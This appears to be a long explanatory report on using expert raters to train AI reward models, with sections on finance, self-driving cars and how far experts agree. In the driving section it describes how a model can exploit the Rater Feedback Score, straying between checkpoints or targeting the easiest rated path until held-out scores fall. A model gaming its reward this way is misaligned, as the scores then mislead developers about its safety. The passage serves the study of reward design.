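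Lawyers' knowledge entered the data through the questions, passages and reference answers. AI judges labelled the answers, and no lawyer checked the labels. Three other language models labelled the same answers, and their labels would have kept the same preferred answer in 91.7% of the pairs. This shows that the labels did not depend heavily on one model, but all four models could misread the same legal phrase. Franzone and colleagues did not use the reward model to train a chatbot, so it is unknown whether doing so would improve the chatbot's legal answers.

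### What makes financial advice hard to judge

Financial advice has to suit the client. Suppose two people of 45 each have $50,000 to invest, and a chatbot recommends a fund that holds energy companies. The fund could be a tolerable risk for a teacher with a secure pension, but it would be a poor choice for an oil engineer who needs the money in two years, because she could lose both her savings and her job if oil prices fell. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, point out that advisers may not know about such risks to a client's work or health. A rater who sees only a short question may have to judge whether the chatbot should have asked for more information before recommending anything.

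Tax and regulation can make sensible advice wrong. Until 2005, Canadians could hold no more than 30% of their registered retirement savings in foreign assets, as Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) note in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*. Advice to put a whole retirement account into a fund that tracks share prices worldwide would have made economic sense, since such a fund is about as diversified as an investment in shares can be, but it would have broken that rule. A rater needs to know the rule for the client's country and type of account, and when it applies.

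The client also needs to know what could go wrong and what the advice costs. Charges are easy to overlook because they look small. At 5% annual growth before charges, $10,000 becomes about $40,800 after 30 years in a fund that charges 0.2% a year, but about $21,600 in one that charges 2.4%. An answer that recommends the second fund for its excellent management but omits the charge leaves out the most predictable fact about the fund.

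A program can check some of this. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Fin-o1, a financial model trained with rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and logical consistency. Such rewards can check the profit margin in a company's accounts, but not whether the oil engineer can afford the loss.

### Why investment returns cannot replace judgement

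A developer might hope to avoid these judgements by rewarding a chatbot whenever its advice makes money. Luck makes this far too slow. Suppose a chatbot's advice truly adds 2 percentage points a year compared with a simple benchmark, such as an index fund. In any one year, the difference from the benchmark also moves up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the years are independent, the average over N years has a standard error of 10/√N. The t-statistic, which compares the average gain with its standard error, is then expected to be:

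t = 2 / (10/√N) = √N / 5

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 is enough to rule out luck as a likely explanation. Reaching it takes 100 years.

| Years of returns | Expected t-statistic | Chance that the good advice has trailed the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 26% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2% |

After one year, a reward based on returns would penalize this good advice 42% of the time. After 100 years, the measured t-statistic would still have only a 50% chance of exceeding 2, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 years.

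Averaging results over a chatbot's million users would remove only some of the luck, because the users invest in the same markets. If the random part of any two users' results has a correlation of 0.25, averaging reduces the standard deviation from 10 points to 5, and the wait from 100 years to 25.

Linnainmaa and colleagues, for example, measured up to 14 years of returns for nearly half a million clients of Canadian financial advisers. Before charges and after adjusting for risk, the clients together beat a market benchmark by 0.14% a year, with a t-statistic of 0.15. Even with all those clients pooled, the standard error was therefore almost one percentage point, so the advice could have been adding or losing more than 1% a year undetected.

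The effect of costs was much easier to detect. After fund charges, clients trailed the benchmark by about 3% a year, with a t-statistic of −3.4 in the most detailed model. Returns can therefore reveal consistently expensive advice, but a rater can read a fund's charges on the day of the recommendation instead of waiting 14 years. Raters who label advice by its charges, diversification and suitability judge it on what was knowable at the time.

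### Are financial advisers good judges of financial advice?

If returns cannot supply the labels, experts must, and financial advisers are the obvious choice. Linnainmaa and colleagues had unusually good evidence about what advisers believe, because they could see how 3,276 of them invested their own money between 1999 and 2013. A common explanation for expensive advice is that advisers earn commissions on what they sell. An adviser who knew the advice was poor would presumably not follow it with their own money.

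| Average behaviour | Clients | Advisers' own money |
|---|---|---|
| Share held in index or other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Previous year's performance rank of funds bought (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
| Yearly fund charges | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Yearly turnover in ordinary accounts | 34% | 52% |

The advisers made the same mistakes as their clients, often slightly bigger ones. They bought funds that had recently done well, avoided cheap index funds and traded often. Even counting the commissions they received on their own purchases, their returns after all charges were about as poor as their clients'. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, when they had no clients to impress. Most had rated their own financial knowledge as high.

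The habits came at least partly from the advisers. Linnainmaa and colleagues studied clients who had to change advisers because their old one had died, retired or left the industry, and found that the adviser still strongly influenced the charges these clients paid. Advisers who chased past returns also tended to have clients who did.

Linnainmaa and colleagues do not dismiss conflicts of interest. Their data come from two Canadian firms, and other advisers may behave differently. A firm could also profit by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive funds, although the advisers in this study were independent and the firms did little to select them. The data end in 2013, and cheap index funds have become more popular since then.

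An experiment gives stronger evidence of conflicts of interest. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors posing as clients to meet financial advisers. Some brought portfolios that chased recent returns, a habit that benefits advisers who earn money from sales. Others held shares in their own employer, or a diversified portfolio of index funds with very low fees, which offered advisers little income. The advisers often encouraged clients to chase returns, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even on clients who already had the index fund portfolio.

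That last result is hard to defend as personalised advice, but the experiment cannot show what the advisers believed. An adviser who sincerely thinks skilled managers beat the market would also tell a client to sell an index fund, and could easily have a conflict of interest as well. Schoar told Congress that paying advisers through the fees they generate can lead to serious conflicts, and that poorly informed customers make it harder for honest advisers to compete.

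### What a model would learn from typical advisers

The difference between these explanations matters to a developer who hires advisers as raters. Labelling normally pays a fixed rate, so an adviser gains nothing by preferring the expensive fund. An adviser who recommends such funds only for the commission could therefore give honest labels, but one who believes in them would still give bad ones. The advisers' own portfolios suggest that many do believe in them.

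Suppose one answer recommends a broad index fund that charges 0.2%, and the other recommends last year's best-performing fund, which charges 2.4%. If 80% of advisers prefer the second answer, the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and training makes the chatbot give that advice more often. Hiring more advisers would not help, just as hiring more crowd workers would not correct a false belief they share about ibuprofen. The chatbot would learn to give typical professional advice and to sound as confident as a professional.

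The advisers in the Canadian study stayed in business by attracting and keeping clients, so client approval has already shaped who the typical adviser is, much as raters' approval shapes a chatbot's answers. Reuter and Schoar note that better advisers may not earn more when customers cannot tell good advice from bad. Investors in the experiment with AI advisers could barely tell the difference. A developer who uses experienced advisers as raters instead of ordinary users may therefore bring back some of the errors the developer hoped to avoid.

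Typical advice can still be better than none. Reuter and Schoar argue that its value depends on what the client would otherwise have done. Someone too nervous to invest alone might leave $10,000 in a bank account at 1% interest, where it would grow to about $13,500 after 30 years. The expensive fund in the example above produced $21,600. A chatbot that copied typical advisers could help that person but harm someone who already owned the index fund.

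Requiring qualifications would not remove the problem. Many of the Canadian advisers could have met PRBench's basic requirement for finance, since six years' experience was enough. PRBench also screened its experts with an assessment, however. A second reviewer, which Akyürek and colleagues used, would catch one person's odd opinion more easily than a belief common across the profession.

Some financial knowledge is well tested. Reuter and Schoar describe the benefits of diversification and low charges as well understood, while the best portfolio for a particular household remains an open research question. As in medicine, the tested knowledge can go in the rubric, which leaves advisers to judge whether a recommendation fits the client. The rubric needs outside scrutiny because a company that sells funds could write it to favour its own products. Reuter and Schoar warn that neither households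 nor regulators can easily see such conflicts of interest inside an algorithm.

A developer can also test advisers before using their labels, for example by asking them to choose between two funds that track the same index and differ only in their charges. The cheaper fund is the better choice, so an adviser who prefers the more expensive one should not label harder cases, whatever their qualifications.

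## What does expert feedback add to self-driving cars?

A driver who pulls out too early may find out within seconds, whereas it can take a century of investment returns to tell good advice from luck. Developers of self-driving cars also have millions of miles of recorded driving to copy, and simulators in which a car can crash without hurting anyone. They usually begin with imitation, in which a model receives the camera images from a recorded drive and learns to predict the path the vehicle took next. Paying experts for feedback is worthwhile only if their judgement improves on what the model can learn without them.

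### Why copying recorded driving is not enough

When a delivery van blocks the lane, waiting behind it and steering around it may both be reasonable, but the recording contains only one of them. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lu, Huang and colleagues write, "Demonstrations record what happened, not what should have happened." The usual measure of imitation, average distance error, is the mean gap between the predicted and recorded positions, so it penalizes the other reasonable choice. It can also miss real faults. Yang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that two paths can be equally far from the recording even though one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates sharply.

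Small errors also build up. A car that drifts slightly from the centre of its lane encounters a view slightly different from the recordings, so it responds a little worse and drifts further. Competent drivers rarely drift like this, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery for the car to copy.

Dangerous scenes are rare too. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles of unusual situations, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for Waymo's competition based on the data, gives 0.003%, but the mileage figures work out to 0.03%. Because these scenes are so rare, a model could copy ordinary driving almost perfectly and still fail in them.

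Recordings of human driving are sometimes a good substitute for a rater's opinion. For *DriveCritic* (2025), annotators chose between a human driver's recorded path and an alternative. They preferred the driver's path in 91.7% of 663 pairs that traded lane-keeping against progress, but in 60.4% of 503 pairs that differed only in progress. A developer who assumed the driver's path was always better would mislabel about 40% of the pairs that differed only in progress.

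### Who is an expert when most adults drive?

A driving licence does little to distinguish an expert from a crowd worker. Driving experience is also only part of what a rater needs. Raters compare several paths that nobody drove, drawn as lines over camera images, rather than reacting to one live scene, and they have to apply the same standard to hundreds of scenes.

Xu and colleagues describe their raters as trained experts but don't specify a licence or driving record, or report how often two raters agreed. The raters' advantage over ordinary drivers comes from a written marking scheme and a viewing tool that lets them replay a scene, consult the map, and see what other road users did next. Seeing what happened next could also mislead them, because a rater who knows that a cyclist stopped in time may score a path too highly even though it relied on the cyclist stopping.

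### How Waymo's raters score a path

The WOD-E2E dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, filmed by eight cameras. The segments include construction zones, animals on the road and pedestrians who behave unexpectedly. They come from both autonomous and manual driving, so the recorded path was not always driven by a human. Waymo offers its open data to outside researchers for non-commercial use, and Xu and colleagues do not say that the company's own taxis learn from these ratings.

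A rater first finds the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 five-second paths from that point, and software reduces them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Raters pick three, including at least one they consider appropriate, and score each from 0 to 10.

Every path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. Suppose a cyclist wobbles into the lane, and on the planned path the car slows down too late (−2), passes too close (−2) and then brakes harder than it needs to (−1). The path scores 5, and Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

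The rule is surprisingly lenient towards a single serious fault. A path that passes too close but does everything else well scores 8, the same as a path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. The written rule lets raters deduct extra points when several faults occur together, but not for a single fault, and it has no safety veto like the one in *ProMedical*.

### From three ratings to a score for any path

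A model's path will rarely match any of the three rated paths exactly. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) therefore gives credit for being close to one. It draws a rectangle, called a trust region, around each rated path's position at three seconds and again at five seconds. At 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) or faster, the limits are:

| Time | To either side | Ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
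| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

The limits shrink at lower speeds, to half these distances below walking pace. A model's path that falls inside the rectangle receives the rater's full score. Outside it, the score falls quickly:

score = rater's score × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the limit, measured in whichever direction gives the larger result. Suppose the model follows a path rated 10 but is 5 metres too far ahead at three seconds. Then d is 5/4 = 1.25, and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.25 = 5.6. At five seconds it is 7 metres too far ahead, which is within the limit, so it scores 10. The average is 7.8. If another rated path gives a higher score at either time, the calculation uses that one instead. Any final score below 4 becomes 4.

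Because the minimum is 4, training on this score does not favor a harmless mistake over a fatal one when both are far from the rated paths. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the model turns right where every rated path turns left, and it scores 4. A path into a wall would also score 4 if it were far enough from the rated paths, and so would a sensible path that the raters had not considered.

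The rectangles cause the opposite problem, because 1.8 metres is about half the width of a lane. A car could drive that far to the side of a path rated 10, cross the lane markings and still receive full marks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that training on rewards can overfit to such thresholds, and that preference labels depend on the raters' instructions and on how the scene is presented.

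The supplement to *WOD-E2E* compares the RFS with results from a simulator called Waymax. A simulated car followed the rated paths while other road users reacted to it, and the researchers measured collisions, progress, departures from the road and similar outcomes. The RFS picked the same best path as the simulator 82% of the time, compared with 51% for average distance error and about 33% for guessing among three paths.

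This is better evidence of validity than most medical or legal projects can offer, because the simulator did not depend on the raters' opinions. But the car followed the same paths the raters had scored, so the check supports their judgement more than the formula that extends it to new paths. It also provides the least evidence about the scenes where people are most useful. Xu and colleagues argue that automatic measures cope badly with hazards such as a flock of birds, and that they wrongly penalise a car for leaving the road to avoid a crash.

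### Training on fewer than 500 labelled scenes

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used the raters' scores for training in *Poutine*. Their model, with about 3 billion parameters, first learned to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. They then trained it with GRPO on the 479 scenes with public ratings, using one frame per scene and eight proposed paths per frame. The RFS formula took the place of a reward model, using 1,437 human ratings to score any path the model proposed.

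Poutine's score on Waymo's hidden test set rose from 7.91 to 7.99, and it came top of the 2025 leaderboard. Scores run from 4 to 10, so the gain is about 1% of the range. Ordinary driving recordings appear to have contributed more. Adding the Japanese driving to the first stage raised the score on the public scenes from 7.95 to 8.12, although the two gains are not strictly comparable because they come from different scenes.

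Imitation had also nearly reached its limit by this measure. The recorded driving scored only 8.13 on the public scenes, either because raters found fault with it or because it fell outside the rectangles around the paths they had scored. To score much higher, a model has to drive differently from the recording in ways that raters approve of.

The reward and the test used the same kind of score, so the gain does not necessarily mean greater safety, as with *ProMedical*. Xu and colleagues still recommend a reward that matches the test. They note that another model, AutoVLA, which was rewarded on average distance error, gained less from reinforcement learning.

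Lu and colleagues describe two ways for a model to exploit the score. The formula scores only the positions at three and five seconds, so the car can stray between those times without losing points. It also takes the best match among the three rated paths, so a model can learn to aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. For training, they checked the position at every second and combined the three ratings into a weighted average. With this reward, their model reached 8.21 on 100 held-out scenes under the standard RFS, compared with 7.99 when they trained on the standard formula. They used those same 100 scenes to pick the best saved version of the model, so both figures are probably somewhat too high.

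Their work also shows why good ratings may teach a model very little. Because GRPO compares the paths in a group, the ratings have almost no effect if all of a model's proposals follow the lane at nearly the same speed. Lu and colleagues made their model propose paths for eight manoeuvres, such as turning, braking and changing lanes. Versions that proposed 16 paths for a single manoeuvre reached a peak score below 8.00 and then got worse. In one of them, the score kept rising on the training scenes but fell on the held-out scenes, which is a typical sign that a model is exploiting its reward.

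Newer systems have scored higher than Poutine. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, report a score of 8.135 on the hidden test. They left an existing driving model unchanged and trained a small controller that sets how strongly the model's written reasoning influences its path. The controller was trained on 120 rated scenes. On 358 others, it raised the score from 8.24 to 8.30, again a small gain from the ratings.

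### When a high score hides a threat

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked annotators the simpler question of whether a model's path adds a threat. Their method, FluidTest, shows the annotator the model's path beside the recorded one, which they call the expert's path. The annotator can answer yes, no or impossible to judge. A taxonomy of 32 threats, based on California's official driver handbook, then helps to explain each decision.

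Sun and colleagues applied this to 151 of Waymo's public scenes. They found an added threat in 65% of the paths from their version of Poutine and in 51% of those from RAP, another leading system. Poutine had the lowest average distance error of the three systems they tested, but the most paths with added threats. Even in the highest of ten RFS bands, 40% of the scenes contained an added threat, though that band may contain few scenes, since they tested only 151.

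Their examples of paths with a perfect RFS of 10 show two problems. In one scene, the recorded car yields to a cyclist on the left, but Poutine's path does not. The path that Waymo's raters scored 10 does not yield either, so the dispute is about what good driving requires, and better raters might settle it. In another, a third system called VMA makes a left turn that heads towards the edge of the road. The rated path turns correctly, but the formula treats VMA's path as close enough, so fixing this problem requires a better formula.

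Annotators were told to flag possible future risks and unnecessary manoeuvres as well as immediate dangers, so the 65% figure does not mean that two thirds of the paths were about to cause a crash. Collision threats appeared in 17% of Poutine's paths, while 33% had faults that FluidTest classes as poor driving quality. The method also treats the recorded path as the standard, although Waymo's raters did not always give that path full marks.

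Rowe and colleagues had not released their code or trained model, so Sun and colleagues built their own version of Poutine. Its RFS of 7.89 is close to the 7.91 that the original Poutine scored before reinforcement learning, so the results also don't show that reinforcement learning on expert scores failed. To find out whether training on raters' scores removes threats, researchers would have to run FluidTest on the same model before and after that training.

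FluidTest also offers some evidence about who can do this kind of rating. Five people labelled Poutine's paths, three of them researchers on the project. The researchers agreed on 79% of the scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa (an extension of Cohen's kappa to three or more raters) of 0.71. The other two were less consistent, and Sun and colleagues found that they struggled to picture the car's motion from a line drawn on an image.

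The comparison does not support the conclusion that experts make better raters. Only one of the three researchers knew the full list of threats at the start. The other two were at first about as inconsistent as the outsiders, and improved after Sun and colleagues added more worked examples to the instructions. The outsiders did not receive the same training. The group is also very small, and people who helped to develop a method are likely to share its idea of a threat.

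If training is what matters, good driving labels could be quick to produce. Annotators averaged about five seconds per scene in one measurement and seven in another, so one person could label all 151 scenes in under 20 minutes. That is less time than a doctor in the *ProMedical* project needed for a single comparison.

### Learning from drivers who take the wheel

When drivers take control from the software, a company can record the takeovers across its fleet without paying anyone to label them. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers or safety testers supervised the software. Each log covers the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after it.

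A takeover is an imperfect label, partly because drivers often act late. If a street cleaner steps into the road, the car should brake at once, but the driver might wait two seconds to see whether it does, then brake hard. A model that copies the recording learns to brake late and hard too.

Some takeovers are unnecessary. A nervous driver may interrupt a sensible manoeuvre, and nobody finds out what would have happened if the car had completed it. Copying the driver could then teach the model to avoid a good manoeuvre. The reason for a takeover also matters. About 36% of these takeovers concerned navigation, such as the car failing to follow a right-turn instruction, which may be inconvenient but not dangerous. When a driver doesn't intervene, the car may have driven well, or the driver may not have been paying attention.

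Ren and colleagues tried to correct the labels before training on them. They shifted each driver's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and added variations of the car's own plans in case the takeover had been unnecessary. A scoring model then ranked these candidates. It had learned to favour paths close to recorded driving, but to give the recorded path a lower score in the six seconds before a takeover. If a candidate scored clearly higher than the recorded path in that window, it became the new example for the car to imitate. This happened for about a third of the examples in the window.

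They tested the results in 587 simulated scenes rebuilt from other takeovers. A drive succeeded if it passed automatic checks, including those for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs.

| Training method | Successful drives |
|---|---|
| None (the model already in the cars) | 70.9% |
| Copying the recorded takeovers | 75.3% |
| Training the car's planner directly on the scoring model's marks | 77.3% |
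| Copying the corrected examples | 81.6% |

Even uncorrected takeovers were useful overall, but copying them lowered the success rate from 86.9% to 84.9% when another vehicle cut in. This difference of about five scenes could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if some drivers had reacted late or without good reason.

Training the planner directly on the scoring model's scores worked less well than using the scores to choose examples. Ren and colleagues suggest that this was because the planner began to produce paths unlike those the scoring model had been trained to score. Reward models for chatbots can also give unreliable scores to responses unlike those in their training data.

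The simulated traffic followed its recorded movements and did not react to the car, so success in these tests may not carry over to real roads. Some corrections were also wrong. In two of the four takeovers Ren and colleagues illustrate, shifting the driver's steering earlier produced some paths that left the drivable area. The scoring model is supposed to reject such paths, and trained raters could check a sample of its choices before the car learns from them.

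## How far do experts agree with one another?

Agreement varied widely across the projects described so far. Physicians checking reasoning steps for *MedPRMBench* reached a kappa of 0.691, professionals marking PRBench answers reached 0.589, and three psychiatrists scoring mental-health replies had an overall ICC of 0.269. Experts also disagree in their ordinary work, so the fairest way to judge these figures is to compare them with that disagreement.

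### Agreement in ordinary medical practice

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 US pathologists each diagnose 60 slides of breast tissue. Three leading specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for each slide, working first alone and then together. The pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66.

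The last column below comes from a separate study in which pathologists looked again at biopsies they had already diagnosed. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites that study.

| Diagnosis | Matched the specialists | Matched their own earlier diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, without atypia | 87% | Not given |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 53% |
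| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% |

Pathologists rarely missed invasive cancer, but they called atypia, which lies between benign tissue and early cancer, something milder in 35% of readings and something more serious in 17%. When the three specialists worked alone, they all gave the same diagnosis for only 75% of the slides. Pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnoses of atypia hardly more often than with the specialists' diagnoses, so much of the disagreement probably comes from borderline slides, which the same person may diagnose differently on different readings.

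Elmore and colleagues set a harder task than pathologists usually face, so overall agreement in a working laboratory is probably higher. Atypia made up 30% of their slides, compared with 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice, and the pathologists could not order more tests or ask for a second opinion. Experience helped a little. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the specialists 80% of the time, against 72% for those who read fewer than five.

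*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) tested how well clinicians agreed on diagnoses proposed for the fifth edition of the American manual of mental disorders. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing each other's diagnosis. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but only 0.28 for major depression and about zero for a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression. On average, about 30% of patients at the adult clinics had major depression. At that rate, a kappa of 0.28 means that when one clinician diagnosed it, the other did so only about half the time.

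Regier and colleagues point to patients with several overlapping conditions. One clinician may diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems in a patient, while another decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms. Agreement on PTSD is then high, and agreement on the rest is low.

Agreement also varied by site. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, although both used the same criteria. Kappa therefore depends on the raters and patients as well as the question, so a developer cannot assume that one panel's figure will hold for another.

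Patients may say different things in two interviews. People who rate chatbot answers avoid this cause of disagreement because they all read the same text. But they cannot see the patient or ask a follow-up question, so they may imagine different patients when they read the same message.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, drinking and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The messages varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. Three psychiatrists, with 4, 8 and 13 years of clinical experience, spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. Each then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model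 had written them.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
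| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Every figure in the first column falls in the range that Jafari and colleagues call poor. This is partly because the answers were fairly similar in quality, and the ICC drops when the items being rated differ little. One psychiatrist's average score for severity of harm was 4.73 out of 5, which leaves little room to separate better answers from worse ones. The same three people might have had higher ICCs if they had rated answers from weaker chatbots.

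A fixed difference in strictness between the psychiatrists is enough to produce the negative alpha for boundaries, even if they did not rank the answers in opposite orders. If one rater always gives 4 and another always gives 2, their scores for the same answer always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool differ only about half the time, so alpha is negative. In the data, the most lenient psychiatrist, A, averaged 3.82 on boundaries, while C averaged 2.13 and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2.

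The psychiatrists disagreed on every subject, but somewhat more where the stakes were high. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by how far a typical score lay from the average of the three psychiatrists' scores. The distance was largest for answers about hallucinations (0.602 points) and suicide (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566), and smallest for ADHD (0.461). The paper emphasises suicide and self-harm because those are the most dangerous cases. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale and compares two of ten categories.

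### Three clinical philosophies

After the scoring, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed harmless replies even if they offered little help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and so failed safe replies that were cold enough to make someone close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances, since a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

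The interviews also explain the scores for boundaries. C gave a high mark only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot did not present its reply as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, which further discussion could settle only if one psychiatrist gave up a defensible position.

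Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, which is that their rubric doesn't cover some replies. A reply gets a 2 if it has no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 if it states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor, stays within its role and has no disclaimer fits neither description, so C could reasonably give it a 2 and A a 4. One more sentence in the rubric might have closed much of the gap. The two psychiatrists could still disagree about whether chatbots should have to give disclaimers, but a developer can decide that in advance and ask both to apply the rule.

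In the published rubric, a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless take psychiatrist C's high scores, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, as a sign that C saw the most danger. If C followed the rubric, C considered the answers safer than the other two psychiatrists did, but gave them the lowest marks for boundaries. That would mean C was strict about some qualities but not others.

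Interviewers asked the psychiatrists after the ratings why their scores differed, so the psychiatrists may have given tidier reasons than they had at the time. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so the study cannot separate the effect of a philosophy from personal habit. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study also cannot show how consistent each one's ratings were.

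### Physicians marking HealthBench answers

A much larger set of labels comes from HealthBench, the collection of health conversations that Gunjal and colleagues used to test their models. Physicians read a chatbot's answer and marked whether it met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each combining one conversation, one answer and one of 34 criteria. Of these cases, 94.1% had exactly two graders.

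The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases. Because they marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time, they would have agreed in about 65% of cases by chance. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.37, which is higher than for major depression in the field trials but well below PRBench's 0.589.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated where the variation in the marks came from. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of it, and a typical physician's pass rate was within about 7 percentage points of the average after allowing for the criteria. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since some are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

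The 81.8% residual includes both disagreement and real differences between good and bad answers that both physicians noticed, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case. The kappa gives a rough way to separate the two. A kappa of 0.37 means that two physicians marking the same case share about 37% of the variation. The criterion can account for at most 15.8 points of this, so at least 21 points of the residual are differences between answers on which physicians agreed. That leaves about 60% of all the variation as disagreement that general strictness does not explain.

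Borgohain and Mariathas had little success in explaining why physicians disagreed. No pair of medical specialties differed significantly in how often their cases caused disputes. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. A model that used the full text of each case predicted disputes no better than chance, so a developer could not easily tell in advance which answers needed a second opinion.

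The clearest pattern concerned missing information. A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the conversations by what was uncertain about them.

| Type of uncertainty | Disputed cases | Odds of a dispute, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take "a painkiller" with warfarin. One physician may think a good answer must ask which painkiller, while another may accept general advice to avoid ibuprofen. But if the medical evidence itself is unsettled, both can agree that a good answer should say so, which may be why this kind of uncertainty caused no extra disputes.

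Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also does not appear to control for which criterion was being judged. Criteria about whether a chatbot should ask for more information had the most disputes of any group, at 30.0%, so part of the effect may come from difficult criteria rather than incomplete questions. Asking users for the missing facts is still worthwhile, but it would probably not resolve most disagreements.

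### Physicians judging what a treatment is worth

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions that medical knowledge does not settle. The researchers built 50 cases, each with two reasonable treatments. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want doctors to continue life support, but several clinicians worry that the procedures are out of proportion to the likely benefit.

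Tags record whether each treatment promotes, violates or is neutral toward each of four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and treating people fairly. Eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, with two or three on each case. Pairs of physicians chose the same tag 59.0% of the time, and alpha was 0.527.

Most of the disagreements (83%) were between "neutral" and either "promotes" or "violates". For example, one physician might say that continuing life support violates the duty to avoid harm, while another thinks that this duty is not really at issue. The other 17%, about 7% of all the comparisons, were between "promotes" and "violates". The physicians mostly agreed about the direction of an effect and disagreed about whether it was big enough to count. All eight had helped to write or approve the cases, so physicians who had not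 been involved might have agreed less.

A separate panel of 25 US physicians chose between the two treatments. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.244. If the choices were split about evenly overall, two physicians would pick the same treatment about 62% of the time. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither treatment received more than 70% of the votes. Chandak and colleagues had deliberately left out cases with a clear answer, so the kappa is a poor guide to how often doctors agree in general. It does show that medical qualifications do little to guarantee agreement about what matters most to a patient.

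### Do some raters have consistently different standards?

The psychiatrists differed from one another in a consistent way, whereas raters' general strictness explained almost none of the variation in HealthBench. The contrast is largest for boundaries, where the published scores of psychiatrists A and C imply that about two thirds of the variation in their marks came from which of them gave the mark. The equivalent figure for HealthBench's physicians is 2.4%. The studies used different scales, questions and numbers of raters, any of which could explain the difference.

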